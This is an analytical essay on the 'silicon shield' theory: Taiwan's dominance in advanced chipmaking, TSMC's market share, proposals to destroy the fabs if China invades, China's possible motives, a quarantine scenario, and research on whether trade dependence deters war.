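# The silicon shield and proposals to destroy Taiwan's chip factories in an invasion

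## Taiwan's chip factories and the motives for and against attack

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island about 130 kilometres off its coast. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips, mainly in the factories of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Many people have argued that these factories protect Taiwan because China and its trading partners need the chips, which gives China a reason not to start a war that would stop production. This argument is called the silicon shield. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) later made an almost opposite argument, that Taiwan and the United States should threaten to destroy TSMC's factories and impose other penalties if China invades, so that an invader could not expect to capture a working chip industry.

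Both arguments depend on guesses about what Chinese leaders want, which proponents often leave unstated. The fear that China will attack to get the factories calls for a different remedy from the fear that it will attack to take them away from the United States.

### Fabs, foundries and EUV machines

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries up to billions of tiny switches, or transistors. A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin silicon discs that the maker later cuts into separate chips. Some companies, such as Intel, have traditionally run fabs to make their own designs. A foundry makes chips that other companies design. Any designer can buy capacity at a foundry, as the OECD points out in *The chip landscape*, but other companies can't use a fab that its owner runs only for its own products. TSMC is the largest foundry, and many companies that sell chips under their own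 names depend on it.

The industry sorts chips by "process node", a label in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a newer generation with more transistors in the same space, though below about 16 nanometres the labels reflect marketing nearly as much as measurement. Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced processes in volume production, which in late 2026 means roughly the 5-nanometre generation and newer ones.

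To print features this small, a fab needs light of a very short wavelength. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, made only by the Dutch firm ASML, supply this light and project the chip's pattern onto the wafer. The OECD treats EUV machines as a requirement for any fab at 5 nanometres and below, which is nearly right. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no access to them and has tried to reach 5 nanometres with older machines. Tung (2025), in *Taiwan and the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, expects this to hold down SMIC's yields, the number of usable chips it gets from each wafer. The older machines can therefore probably produce some very advanced chips, but not cheaply or in large quantities.

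Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the chips that train and run AI systems, and TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory that sits beside each processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory into one package, using a technique called CoWoS. According to *AI Chip Components*, by the research group Epoch AI, TSMC essentially controls the world's CoWoS capacity.

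### TSMC's share of the market

Published figures for TSMC's share differ a good deal, mostly because they measure different things. The firm took a record 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to a TrendForce estimate in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers old and cheap chips as well as new ones, but newer chips bring in most of TSMC's revenue. In its second-quarter results, TSMC (2026) attributed 77% of wafer revenue to "advanced technologies", defined as 7 nanometres and finer. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* that this share reached 79% in the third quarter, and that the newest node, 2 nanometres, went from 3% to 8% of wafer revenue within those three months.

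The most commonly quoted figure for Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips (chips that compute, as opposed to memory) is about 90%. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives this figure without a source, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (around 2023) gives the same figure for TSMC. It fits poorly with industry data for 2022, which put 31% of production below 10 nanometres in South Korea and the other 69% in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead until at least 2032*. Both numbers can be right if "most advanced" covers only the most advanced part of that range. Still, the 90% figure deserves some suspicion because it is round and has stayed the same for several years in a fast-moving industry.

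Taiwan has a large but uneven lead in estimated capacity, the number of wafers its fabs could process. Tung, writing for Taiwan's representative office in Singapore, cites a Taiwanese research institute's estimates that TSMC has 85% of world capacity at 4 to 6 nanometres, 69% at 3 and 53% at 2. The 2-nanometre figure probably understates TSMC's position, because the institute assigns 16% of that capacity to Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer with no record of large-scale production (Liao, *Chip competition is getting fierce*, 2026). The institute seems to have counted fabs that did not yet exist. TSMC does face competition at 2 nanometres, however. Intel and Samsung both had chips of that class on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). For all logic chips below 20 nanometres, OECD data for September 2025 put Taiwan's capacity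 at 1.55 million wafers a month, against 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China.

TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026, updated in November). The main exception is the Chinese company Huawei, which has its own manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. TSMC also makes AI chips in Arizona, but in mid-2026 it was still flying all of them to Taiwan for packaging, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. TSMC's share of leading-edge AI chips is the most relevant of these figures to the question of war, because AI chips are the ones that governments now treat as strategic.

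Well-funded rivals have struggled to challenge this position. Liao, an economist at a Taiwanese research institute, attributes their difficulty to the need to reproduce a working prototype on every wafer, every day. The Stimson Center adds that more than 300 chip companies operate in Taiwan, covering every step from design to testing, and that TSMC's engineers developed their methods with those suppliers nearby.

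### The dispute over Taiwan's status

The Communist Party won the Chinese civil war on the mainland in 1949, and the government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan, which has since become a democracy. The People's Republic of China has never governed the island but regards it as Chinese territory. It says it prefers peaceful unification but has not ruled out force. Its leader, Xi Jinping, has said that the issue "should not be passed down generation after generation", and Beijing aims to settle it by 2049, according to *Taiwan*, a chapter in the November 2025 report of the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Xi told the armed forces to be capable of a successful invasion by 2027. That is a deadline for readiness, and Xi has reportedly denied planning to invade in 2027 or 2035. In a June 2025 poll, about 6% of people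 in Taiwan supported unification, even as an eventual outcome. The island's two main parties disagree over how to avoid a war. The governing Democratic Progressive Party puts more weight on arms, and the opposition Kuomintang puts more on dialogue. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but, under a policy of "strategic ambiguity", declines to say whether it would fight.

### Two ways to deter and two motives to attack

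Deterring an attack means persuading a potential attacker that it isn't worth making. McKinney and Harris distinguish two kinds of deterrence, and credit the distinction to Glenn Snyder, who wrote about it in 1959. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the attack fail. A heavy bicycle lock deters thieves this way, because they don't expect to get the bicycle. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens to harm the attacker afterwards. Traffic cameras deter speeding by punishment, because drivers could still speed but slow down to avoid a fine.

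McKinney and Harris argue that denial has become much harder for the United States, since China's forces could now probably overrun the island even against American resistance. In 2021, an unnamed Chinese analyst with naval connections told them that the military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. One person's account of a target is weak evidence of what Chinese forces can do. The general trend is better supported, as the USCC reports new landing barges and amphibious assault ships that would make an invasion easier to carry out at short notice. McKinney and Harris conclude that deterrence should lean more on punishment. Their threat to destroy the fabs counts as punishment because it would not stop troops from landing, although it would also deny China the fabs.

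Whether the fabs matter as a prize depends on why China would attack. One possible reason is the seizure motive, in which China attacks to capture the fabs and use them. CFR rejects this idea, arguing that China wanted the island before there was a semiconductor industry and that captured fabs would stop working without American and allied equipment and support. The first objection shows that chips are not the origin of China's claim, but they could still add to the temptation to attack. The second is a factual claim about how fabs run, and the case against the seizure motive depends heavily on it.

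The deprivation motive for an attack is to stop a rival from getting Taiwan's chips, in this case the United States, whose AI companies get nearly all of their best chips from TSMC. China wouldn't need to run the factories to achieve this. Missiles or a long blockade would cut off the supply as well as an occupation would, and so would the factories' own engineers destroying them.

### A sum for comparing attack with waiting

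It helps to put these reasons on one line. Suppose that Chinese leaders compare attacking with waiting, and write the gain from attacking as

P + rW + D − L − C

where

- P is the political value of taking the island;
- r is the chance, as Chinese leaders see it, that they could keep captured fabs running for China;
- W is the full worth to China of running fabs;
- D is the worth to China of depriving a rival of Taiwan's chips;
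- L is the supply of Taiwanese chips that China has today;
- C is every other cost, including sanctions and the risk that the United States intervenes (and so the risk of losing).

An attack gains P and D, plus W with probability r, and loses C. Waiting gains L because trade continues. The sum above is the value of attacking minus the value of waiting, so attacking looks better when the sum is positive.

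L counts against attack because a war would end the benefit China already gets from Taiwan's fabs without owning them. If we consider only the two terms for China's own chip supply, the total is rW − L, which is above zero only when r is greater than L/W. If China could buy whatever it liked from Taiwan, L would be close to W, and its leaders would have to be almost certain of running the fabs before capture made sense as a way of getting chips. As supplier states withhold more, L shrinks, and so does the chance of success needed to justify the attempt. American export controls have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, so L is already well below W.

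The silicon shield argument is mainly that L is large, and secondarily that America's own need for the chips makes it more likely to fight, which is part of C. The threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs is meant to reduce r to zero, which would eliminate rW but leave D unchanged. If an invader's main aim were to cut off American AI companies, the defenders would achieve it for him by destroying the fabs.

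P does not involve chips, and it is the hardest term to judge. Because the sum compares attacking with waiting, P also rises whenever waiting gets worse. McKinney and Harris call this the "cost of restraint" and think it has been growing for China as people in Taiwan come to feel less Chinese. The extreme case would be a formal declaration of independence. CFR expects that China would then almost certainly attack, whatever the economic damage. That would mean P outweighs L and C combined.

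The sum is an aid to clear thinking, not a forecast. Nobody knows how Xi would weigh national prestige against a supply of processors, and the two may have no common unit. The variables also aren't independent. An attack that did great harm to American industry would raise D, but it would also raise C by making American intervention more likely. Finally, r treats the fabs as either running or not, but a conqueror might get the older production lines working and lose the newest.

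## What China and the United States would lose if the chips stopped

The silicon shield argument rests on China's own need for Taiwan's chips and on the chance that other countries would fight to protect their supply. Taiwanese experts who spoke to the news site Domino Theory in 2024 mostly thought the first part was out of date and were divided on the second.

### Where the argument came from

The phrase "silicon shield" dates from *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, a newspaper article by Craig Addison (2000), a journalist in Hong Kong. Addison noted that Taiwan had become the world's third-largest producer of information technology hardware. He argued that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply, wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies, and badly hurt firms such as Dell and Cisco, which bought parts in Taiwan. Washington had never promised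 to defend the island, but Addison thought this dependence made intervention "highly probable". He cited the Gulf War of 1991 as a precedent because, in his view, it had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with its freedom.

The argument works only if Chinese leaders understand the dependence. Addison doubted that China's generals understood it, but he was confident that the president, Jiang Zemin, did. Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics.

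In May 2001, when Addison previewed his book *Silicon Shield* in the Taipei Times (2001), he called American intervention "certain", where he had earlier called it "highly probable". President George W. Bush had said the month before that the American military would protect Taiwan. Addison also expected the heads of Dell and Cisco, both well connected to Bush, to press him to intervene once their parts stopped arriving. But one president's remark is weak evidence that intervention was certain, and companies short of parts might just as well press for a quick settlement.

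Addison was writing about notebook computers and network equipment as much as about chips. Neither article says that China itself needs Taiwan's chips, a claim that Denny Roy of the East-West Center, writing in Asia Times in autumn 2025, calls the "updated version" of the theory. The claim may have entered the theory with Addison's book, since Hsieh's (2019) summary of the book and a later documentary mentions a disincentive for China to hurt its own economy. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, told Domino Theory that the claim was truer in 2000 than it is now. At that time, China needed Taiwanese help to build up its technology sector, and TSMC wanted Chinese workers and customers.

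The phrase became much better known after Tsai (2021), Taiwan's president at the time, used it in one sentence of *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. She wrote that the chip industry lets Taiwan protect itself and others from authoritarian attempts "to disrupt global supply chains". Her claim differs slightly from Addison's, since it describes a reliable supplier in a trade dispute at least as well as it describes a deterrent to invasion. Her case for supporting Taiwan rests far more on its democracy and its position in the chain of islands off the Asian coast. A few months later, in January, the Taipei Times (2022) reported that a Taiwanese ministry had played the phrase down and preferred to speak of Taiwan's "important position in the global supply chain".

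### How much of China's supply comes from Taiwan

Domino Theory put Taiwan's share of China's chip imports at about 36% in 2024. Roy gives a similar figure of about a third, though he seems to be measuring Taiwan's share of all China's semiconductors. CFR reported in about 2023 that China made only about 16% of the chips it needed and imported more than $400 billion of them. If the other 84% came from abroad and Taiwan supplied 36% of that, Taiwan's share of all the chips China used was about 30%. Taiwan's share of the imports would be worth something like $145 billion a year. The figures come from slightly different years, so this is only a rough size for L.

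Neither share distinguishes between kinds of chips, but the loss would depend heavily on the kind. China could eventually replace many older chips because it has been building its own fabs for them. According to Fan (2026), in *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, former White House official David Feith worries that other countries could come to depend on China for older chips and that China could use its control of the supply to coerce them. American rules keep China from buying the best AI chips, so an attack couldn't deprive it of many of those.

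The remainder is mostly advanced chips for other uses, such as the processors in phones and laptops. China still buys the best of these that Taiwan makes. In 2025, for example, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released a phone with a processor that it designed itself and TSMC made at 3 nanometres. China also assembles phones and computers for foreign brands, and these need Taiwanese chips too. Losing the chips would idle Chinese assembly plants, including those making goods for export.

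Some of the chips China imports leave the country again, either inside other products or as chips after packaging or testing, so gross import figures are a better measure of the trade China would lose than of the chips it uses at home. China is also a large exporter of chips. DIGITIMES's *China's 1H26 IC exports jump 96% on AI hardware demand* (2026) cites customs data showing that these exports reached $177.28 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier.

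China and Hong Kong took an average of 57% of Taiwan's exports of chips and data processing units between 2017 and 2022, but only 30.9% in 2025, according to the chart site Voronoi. The American share rose over the same period from 4% to 29.7%. China may still be buying as much as before, because the AI boom has greatly enlarged Taiwan's total exports. If the total had merely doubled, 30.9% of it would be worth slightly more than 57% of the old one. But American purchases have grown faster than China's, and so has the amount the United States would lose if the chips stopped.

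### What export controls have already removed

The American export controls of 2022 cover AI chips made in Taiwan because the chips are made with American designs and tools. TSMC had already stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, after Washington tightened its rules on that company.

Taiwan added its own restriction in June 2025, when its government put Huawei and SMIC on a list of organisations that Taiwanese firms need a permit to supply with strategic high-technology goods. Since American rules already kept TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the listing probably mattered more for other goods, such as materials and equipment for building fabs. The listing is also a hint that Taiwan's government puts little faith in the first half of the shield. If it had more faith, it would want China's leading chip companies to depend on Taiwan as heavily as possible, which the permit requirement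 makes harder.

In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences case by case for sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chip to China, which it had previously blocked. TSMC makes the H200 with a 5-nanometre-generation process, so it counts as leading-edge, although Nvidia has since released more powerful chips. Each H200 that reaches China adds a little to L. But the licences only matter if Chinese companies buy the chips, and their government has reasons to discourage them.

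Chinese AI companies had also been renting computing time on Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. An American rule in force since 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. L should include rented chips as well as imported ones, because a war would cut Chinese companies off from both.

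Some of the reduction is China's own choice. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, reports in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Hsiao takes this as evidence against the seizure motive, since a government that planned to capture TSMC would have little reason to wean its companies off it. That seems right up to a point, but a careful planner might do the same to prepare for a war that destroyed the fabs. Either way, the first half of the shield weakens, because China has less to lose by attacking as it learns to live without Taiwan's chips.

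In December 2022, two months after the first broad controls, the Taipei Times (2022) published a warning that a complete cut-off from advanced chips could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading". This overstates the danger, because C would remain even if L fell to zero. But every restriction that slows China's AI industry does remove a reason for China to keep the peace, and the governments imposing the restrictions have evidently decided that the benefits outweigh this risk.

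### What a war would cost everyone else

American dependence on Taiwan's chips, the second half of the shield, has grown in the meantime. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (Roger Liu, 2026) cites estimates by American agencies that Taiwan supplies more than 90% of the advanced logic chips the United States imports. TSMC's chips also go into F-35 fighters and secure communications networks. Hsiao adds that Nvidia's newest AI platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan, and that OpenAI chose TSMC to manufacture its first in-house AI chip.

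Estimates of the damage vary enormously, largely because they assume different wars. The most quoted figure, about $10 trillion, comes from Bloomberg Economics in January 2024. It modeled a war that drew in the United States, and assumed that Taiwan's output would fall by 40%, the world would lose Taiwan's chips, and trade between China and the American side would largely stop. In that scenario, world output fell by about 10% in the first year, China's by 16.7% and the United States' by 6.7%. In a second scenario, a blockade without a wider war, world output fell by 5%, China's by 8.9% and the United States' by 3.3%. The model predates most of the recent spending on AI, so it probably understates what the United States would lose today.

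Only part of the estimated $10 trillion loss would come from losing Taiwan's chips. A war between the two largest economies would be ruinous even if Taiwan made no chips, and much of China's large loss in the model comes from broken trade with its customers. The silicon shield adds to deterrence only through the extra loss from stopping the fabs. The research firm Rhodium Group came closer to isolating that loss in December 2022, when it estimated that companies dependent on Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion in annual revenue under a blockade. But revenue overstates economic loss, since the same chip can be counted several times as it passes from a component maker to a computer maker to a shop.

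Roger Liu cites studies with milder estimates, in which a major disruption in Taiwan raises American prices for logic chips by more than 50%. CFR expects a world depression in which companies from Apple to General Motors would struggle to produce anything. The difference presumably depends mainly on whether a missing chip has a substitute. If it does, buyers bid up the price of the remaining supply, but without a substitute a $40,000 car can sit unfinished for lack of a part worth a few dollars, as happened to many carmakers in the 2021 shortage. CFR's forecast is closer to the truth for the most advanced chips, at least for the first few years. CFR notes that a single building on TSMC's campus makes Apple's most advanced processors.

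### TSMC's factories in America

Many people in Taiwan fear that the United States will lose interest in defending the island once it can make the chips at home, and American politicians have given them reason to. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested that the United States stop defending Taiwan once it no longer needed Taiwanese chips. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Taiwan should move half of its advanced chipmaking capacity to the United States. Taiwan's chief trade negotiator refused, and both of the island's main parties oppose the idea, according to Roy.

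The United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement in January 2026. Taiwanese companies committed to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term. Taiwanese officials have called it "impossible" to move 40% of the island's capacity, but that would be a much larger shift than meeting 40% of American demand. Only one of TSMC's six planned fabs in Arizona was running in early 2026. *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein, 2026) cites a newspaper report that the plan has since grown to ten plants and about $250 billion.

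For now these factories do little to reduce American dependence on Taiwan. Their wafers still go to Taiwan for packaging, and at a Taipei forum in June 2026 Feith dismissed rumours that America would stop needing the island within 18 months. Kristy Hsu, a Taiwanese economist, told Domino Theory in 2024 that the Arizona plants would supply less than 5% of American demand, but she was describing a much smaller project, so her estimate is probably too low for the present one. The newest processes also start in Taiwan. TSMC has said it won't move its research and development abroad, and Roger Liu reports that senior Taiwanese science officials want the most advanced research to stay on the island. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said at the same forum as Feith that a visit to Taiwan's chip-making cities would show that the island isn't being hollowed out.

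The reply about research looks more durable than the one about packaging. Packaging is in Taiwan because TSMC built the plants there, and Feith himself wants such plants in America, along with factories for circuit boards and older chips. If they are built, wafers made in Arizona will no longer need to cross the Pacific. Research is harder to move because it depends on thousands of engineers working near their suppliers. But research matters for the next generation of chips, and a country with complete factories of its own could keep making the current generation for years after losing Taiwan, which it might find tolerable.

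The Stimson Center instead replies that joint investment will bind Taiwan and the United States together and strengthen the shield. In partial support of this, Domino Theory counts at least 41 notices to Congress of new American arms sales to Taiwan since talks about the Arizona fab began in 2017, compared with 27 in the decade before. But China's military pressure on Taiwan grew over the same years, and would have led to more arms sales even without the fab. Factories in Arizona would also survive an invasion of Taiwan. They give Taiwanese companies a large stake in America, but they give America a stake in Taiwan only while they need the island's parts, engineers and new processes. The Stimson Center acknowledges that American pressure to move production has made people in Taiwan trust the United States less.

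Lutnick has argued that moving the factories would make Taiwan safer, because a United States that got 95% of its chips from the island would be in no position to fight once China cut them off. Roy answers that an F-35 takes 18 months to build and a destroyer five years, so a chip shortage would reduce the supply of new weapons later without stopping American forces from fighting now. This answer is convincing about weapons but less so about politics, since a president facing an economic collapse might well prefer a bargain with Beijing that restored the chip supply. Dependence on Taiwan gives the United States a reason to fight but also gives China leverage, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

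### Whether chips are a reason for America to fight

Goldstein, writing in November 2026, reverses the Taiwanese worry and fears that TSMC's American factories will pull the United States into a war. He thinks the investment may come to look like "a large bribe" meant to make the island seem indispensable. He argues that protecting fabs in Taiwan can't justify risking war with a highly motivated nuclear power close to its own coast, over interests that are secondary for most Americans. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) made a similar case and added that faith in the shield has probably encouraged Taiwan to spend too little on its own defence. According to Brookings' *A strategy for staying out*, Washington could expect to win a war with few losses when it adopted its policy of strategic ambiguity in 1979, but a war now would be deadly and could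 turn nuclear even if the United States prevailed.

Erickson (2024) describes what might follow if China took Taiwan and most advanced chip production was either destroyed or under Beijing's influence. American alliances in Asia would weaken, and the United States could end up as an embattled "Fortress America" in a world increasingly run from Beijing. Most of this harm comes from the loss of alliances, so it would be nearly as bad if the chips were made somewhere else.

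Another problem with chips as a reason to fight is that fabs are much more fragile than the oil fields in Addison's comparison with Kuwait. Kuwait's oil was still in the ground when the Gulf War ended, and the country was exporting it again within the year, even though Iraqi troops had set wells on fire. Many of TSMC's fabs stand on Taiwan's western plain near the likely landing beaches, and its headquarters is about 12 kilometres from the sea, according to the Taipei Times report of January 2022. Chip production would probably have stopped before American forces arrived, and winning the war would not quickly restore it. The fabs are therefore an excellent reason to prevent a war but a much weaker reason to join one. Chinese planners can work this out too, so they may not find the threat of a war for chips very believable.

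The United States might still intervene. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) points out that the United States supported Taiwan when the island was a dictatorship, long before TSMC mattered, and argues that Washington would still value the island's position even if Taiwan had the economy of Guam. Roy calls the chips "additive", meaning that they strengthen the case for a government that already wants to defend Taiwan but wouldn't persuade one that doesn't. He doubts that President Trump sees Taiwan as a strategic asset at all.

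Keenan Harris's *Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (2026) adapted an existing wargame about nuclear escalation to include a concentrated site of chip production. The preliminary results suggest that the site made deterrence last longer but made it more likely to fail in later rounds. Harris's explanation is that countries may feel compelled to secure a critical resource or deny it to others. Players don't risk their own lives or countries, so the result is weak evidence of how likely these outcomes are in a real crisis. It does illustrate how a shield could become a target. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) argues that this is happening because of AI.

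### Beijing's political aim

In a 2023 interview, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said semiconductors would neither lead China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading (Taipei Times, 2023). He had a commercial interest in keeping his company out of arguments about war, but many scholars agree with him. Chien-Huei Wu, of the Taiwanese research institute Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade for national pride. Hsiao writes that Xi has tied his legacy to unification and wants it regardless of any economic benefit.

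Roy supports the point with cases in which China's leaders put politics before money. Beijing took back Hong Kong in 1997, although many observers in the early 1980s had expected it to let Britain keep running the colony because Hong Kong was so profitable for China. From 2020 Beijing dismantled the city's civil liberties, at some risk to business there. In 1989 the government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in front of the world's press and accepted the sanctions that followed.

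These cases show that Chinese leaders will accept economic losses for political control, but those losses were far smaller than the ones at issue here. Britain handed Hong Kong over by treaty, and the sanctions after 1989 did not cut China's output by a sixth. Roy and CFR both expect China to go to war, however large its losses, if Taiwan seems to be separating for good. In an ordinary year P is smaller, and Beijing can wait. If the decision is close, the prospect of losing a third of its chips might then help persuade it to do so. This is roughly what CFR means when it calls Taiwan's chip industry a "brake" but denies that it is a shield.

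We can't tell from history how much the prospect of losing Taiwan's chips deters China from invading. China has not invaded since Addison's article appeared, but it also didn't invade in the fifty years before, when Taiwan's exports mattered much less. Evidence from other countries may help more. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) asks whether dependence on supply-chain chokepoints deters war in general.

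### A quarantine that leaves the fabs running

Both halves of the shield depend on an attack stopping chip production. Addison made this explicit in 2001, writing that China's hands were tied whether it considered a blockade or a missile barrage. But China could pressure Taiwan without stopping the fabs. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* asks whether China could take over the island's chip industry without invading, and the Hoover Institution's *Eyck Freymann On Why Taiwan Matters* (2026) discusses "quieter forms of coercion" alongside invasion.

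The most discussed of these is a quarantine. China's coast guard would announce that ships bound for Taiwan must submit to Chinese inspection, calling this customs enforcement in its own waters. It could let nearly everything through at first, so TSMC would keep making chips, China would keep receiving its share, and no country's economy would collapse. Beijing would gain a say over who trades with Taiwan and could later delay shipments to countries that displeased it. In the sum, L would survive and C would be much smaller than in a war. The United States would have to decide whether to be the first to use force in response to an inspection rule.

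China has already practised parts of this. Brookings (2026) reported in March that China keeps navy and coast guard ships around Taiwan almost continuously and has declared exclusion zones for exercises that disrupted the island's commerce. Rules in force since June 2024 let its coast guard detain "trespassers" in disputed waters, according to Richards (2025) in *Saving Taiwan's Silicon Scientists*.

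China would find it harder to control chip exports than bulk cargo. Chips are small and valuable, so they mostly leave by air, and a coast guard can't inspect aircraft in flight. China would have to threaten to force down or shoot at cargo planes, which looks much more like war. It could restrict imports more easily. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and its fabs need a steady supply of foreign gases, chemicals and spare parts. The Stimson Center reports that Chinese companies already supply almost all of the world's gallium and germanium, two minerals used in chips, and that Chinese exports of germanium to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

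However, restricting the fabs' inputs would slow production and reduce the supply China had hoped to control. Taiwan and its partners could also refuse to cooperate. TSMC might stop shipments to China, or Washington might ban the sale to China of anything that had passed a Chinese inspection. China could therefore use a quarantine to interrupt Taiwan's chip exports, but would struggle to redirect them to itself. The objection still seriously weakens the case for the silicon shield. The threat of a world depression doesn't deter steps too small to cause one, and China could tighten a quarantine gradually and stop whenever the consequences became too severe.

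## Whether trade dependence prevents war

The silicon shield is a special case of the old idea that trade discourages war. Montesquieu argued in 1748 that trade makes nations depend on each other and softens their behaviour. Shortly before the First World War, Norman Angell argued that trade had made war between great powers too expensive to pursue. People have been wary of the idea since that war broke out. Decades of data on trade and conflict between pairs of countries support Montesquieu on average, but it is harder to say whether the average applies to Taiwan.

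### The effect of trade on conflict

Countries that trade a lot with each other fight less, but this doesn't prove that trade causes peace. Friendly governments let their companies trade more, and wars interrupt trade. To isolate the effect of trade, researchers need something that changes how much two countries trade without otherwise affecting their relations.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, used the growth of air transport to test whether trade makes countries less likely to fight, with data on pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014. Long-range jets and cargo planes made it much cheaper to send goods by air, but some pairs gained far more than others. A ship from Lithuania to Iraq travels about 14,000 kilometres, while a plane flies less than 3,000. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so planes made little difference to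 their trade. Governments did not choose these distances, so if pairs like Lithuania and Iraq traded more as aviation improved, and also became less likely to fight than pairs like Germany and Norway, the extra trade is a plausible cause. An earlier paper, *Trade and Income*, had used the same method to test whether trade makes countries richer.

Doubling the trade between two countries lowers their probability of militarized conflict by roughly 30%, according to a study described in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of the study's researchers co-wrote. Trade also made conflicts less intense and governments less likely to see each other as rivals. The effects were largest in East and Southeast Asia, and China was among the countries where trade reduced the risk most. The study found a similar result using a separate event, the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which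 suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

One weakness of the method is that planes carry people as well as goods. Soderlund studied the opening of Soviet airspace and found that trade rose even in goods that don't usually travel by air. Easier business travel is the probable reason, since cheaper air freight wouldn't affect those goods. Shorter flights may also have brought more students, tourists and diplomats, who may account for some of the peace. If so, the 30% figure overstates the effect of trade alone.

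The 30% reduction also applies to a rate that is already low. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, counted 1,178 disputes in about 267,000 observations of country pairs between 1976 and 2014, a rate of 0.44%. A 30% reduction would lower that to 0.31%. Only 90 of the disputes were wars, which the dataset defines as conflicts with at least 1,000 military deaths. Most of the others were shows of force or smaller uses of force.

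Ito's own results are less encouraging for Taiwan. Countries that trade more with each other have fewer disputes, but the link is strong only between democracies. By Ito's main estimate, it is about a quarter as strong between a democracy and an authoritarian state, as with Taiwan and China or the United States and China. The link disappears between two authoritarian states. Ito's explanation is that voters can remove a government that starts a war with an important trading partner, whereas the Chinese Communist Party doesn't need to win elections. That is probably part of the reason, though an authoritarian government can still fear unemployment and unrest.

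Ito's results are only correlations. Ito tried to isolate cause with a method from an earlier study, but found errors in one of that study's variables and dropped the method when the corrected version produced no usable results. Feng and colleagues have better evidence of causation, and their result for China suggests that trade can restrain an authoritarian state after all.

### From the average pair to one dispute

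Even if trade dependence makes war less likely on average, it may not prevent a war over Taiwan. China claims all of Taiwan as its territory, but most pairs of countries have no such dispute, so conquest has little or no political value for them. The prospect of losing a moderate amount of trade can be enough to deter war in those cases, but the loss would have to be far larger to deter China from invading Taiwan.

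We also can't apply the 30% to an estimate of the risk of invasion. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion in the next ten years at 10%. We can't conclude from the study that doubling trade across the strait would lower that chance to 7%, because this assumes that China and Taiwan behave like the average pair. The calculation also treats the dispute as one between two countries, when much of the shield argument concerns what a third, the United States, would do.

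On average, countries that aviation brought closer together fought less, which is evidence that trade can restrain governments. The shield argument starts from this real effect, and the dispute is over how large it is when the stakes are as high as they are over Taiwan.

China's behaviour towards Taiwan is consistent with trade acting as a partial restraint. Heavy trade has not prevented China's almost constant naval presence around the island, which looks like what Ito's dataset calls a "display of force", but it may have helped to prevent further escalation. *Mutually Assured Disruption* (2024), an article in the journal *World Politics*, argues that economic interdependence is one major reason East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, despite China's rapid rise and several territorial disputes. The article concedes that this is hard to prove. American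 alliances and nuclear weapons were also present throughout those decades.

Most studies of trade and conflict are also limited because they use total imports and exports of finished goods, as IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, points out. They therefore treat a billion dollars' worth of shirts the same as a billion dollars' worth of computers, and largely leave out parts that cross several borders on the way to a finished product, such as the chips on which the silicon shield depends.

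### Goods that a conqueror can't capture

The political scientist Stephen Brooks has argued that conquest pays less when companies spread production over many countries, because an army that takes one country gets only the stages of production located there. Pham and Scholten build on this idea. They think the total volume of trade matters less than whether a conqueror could take over production of the traded goods and keep it running. Oil, farmland and minerals stay usable after an invasion, so a state that fears losing its supply can consider seizing the source. Seizing a factory would not secure the supply of a product that needs specialised inputs from several other countries.

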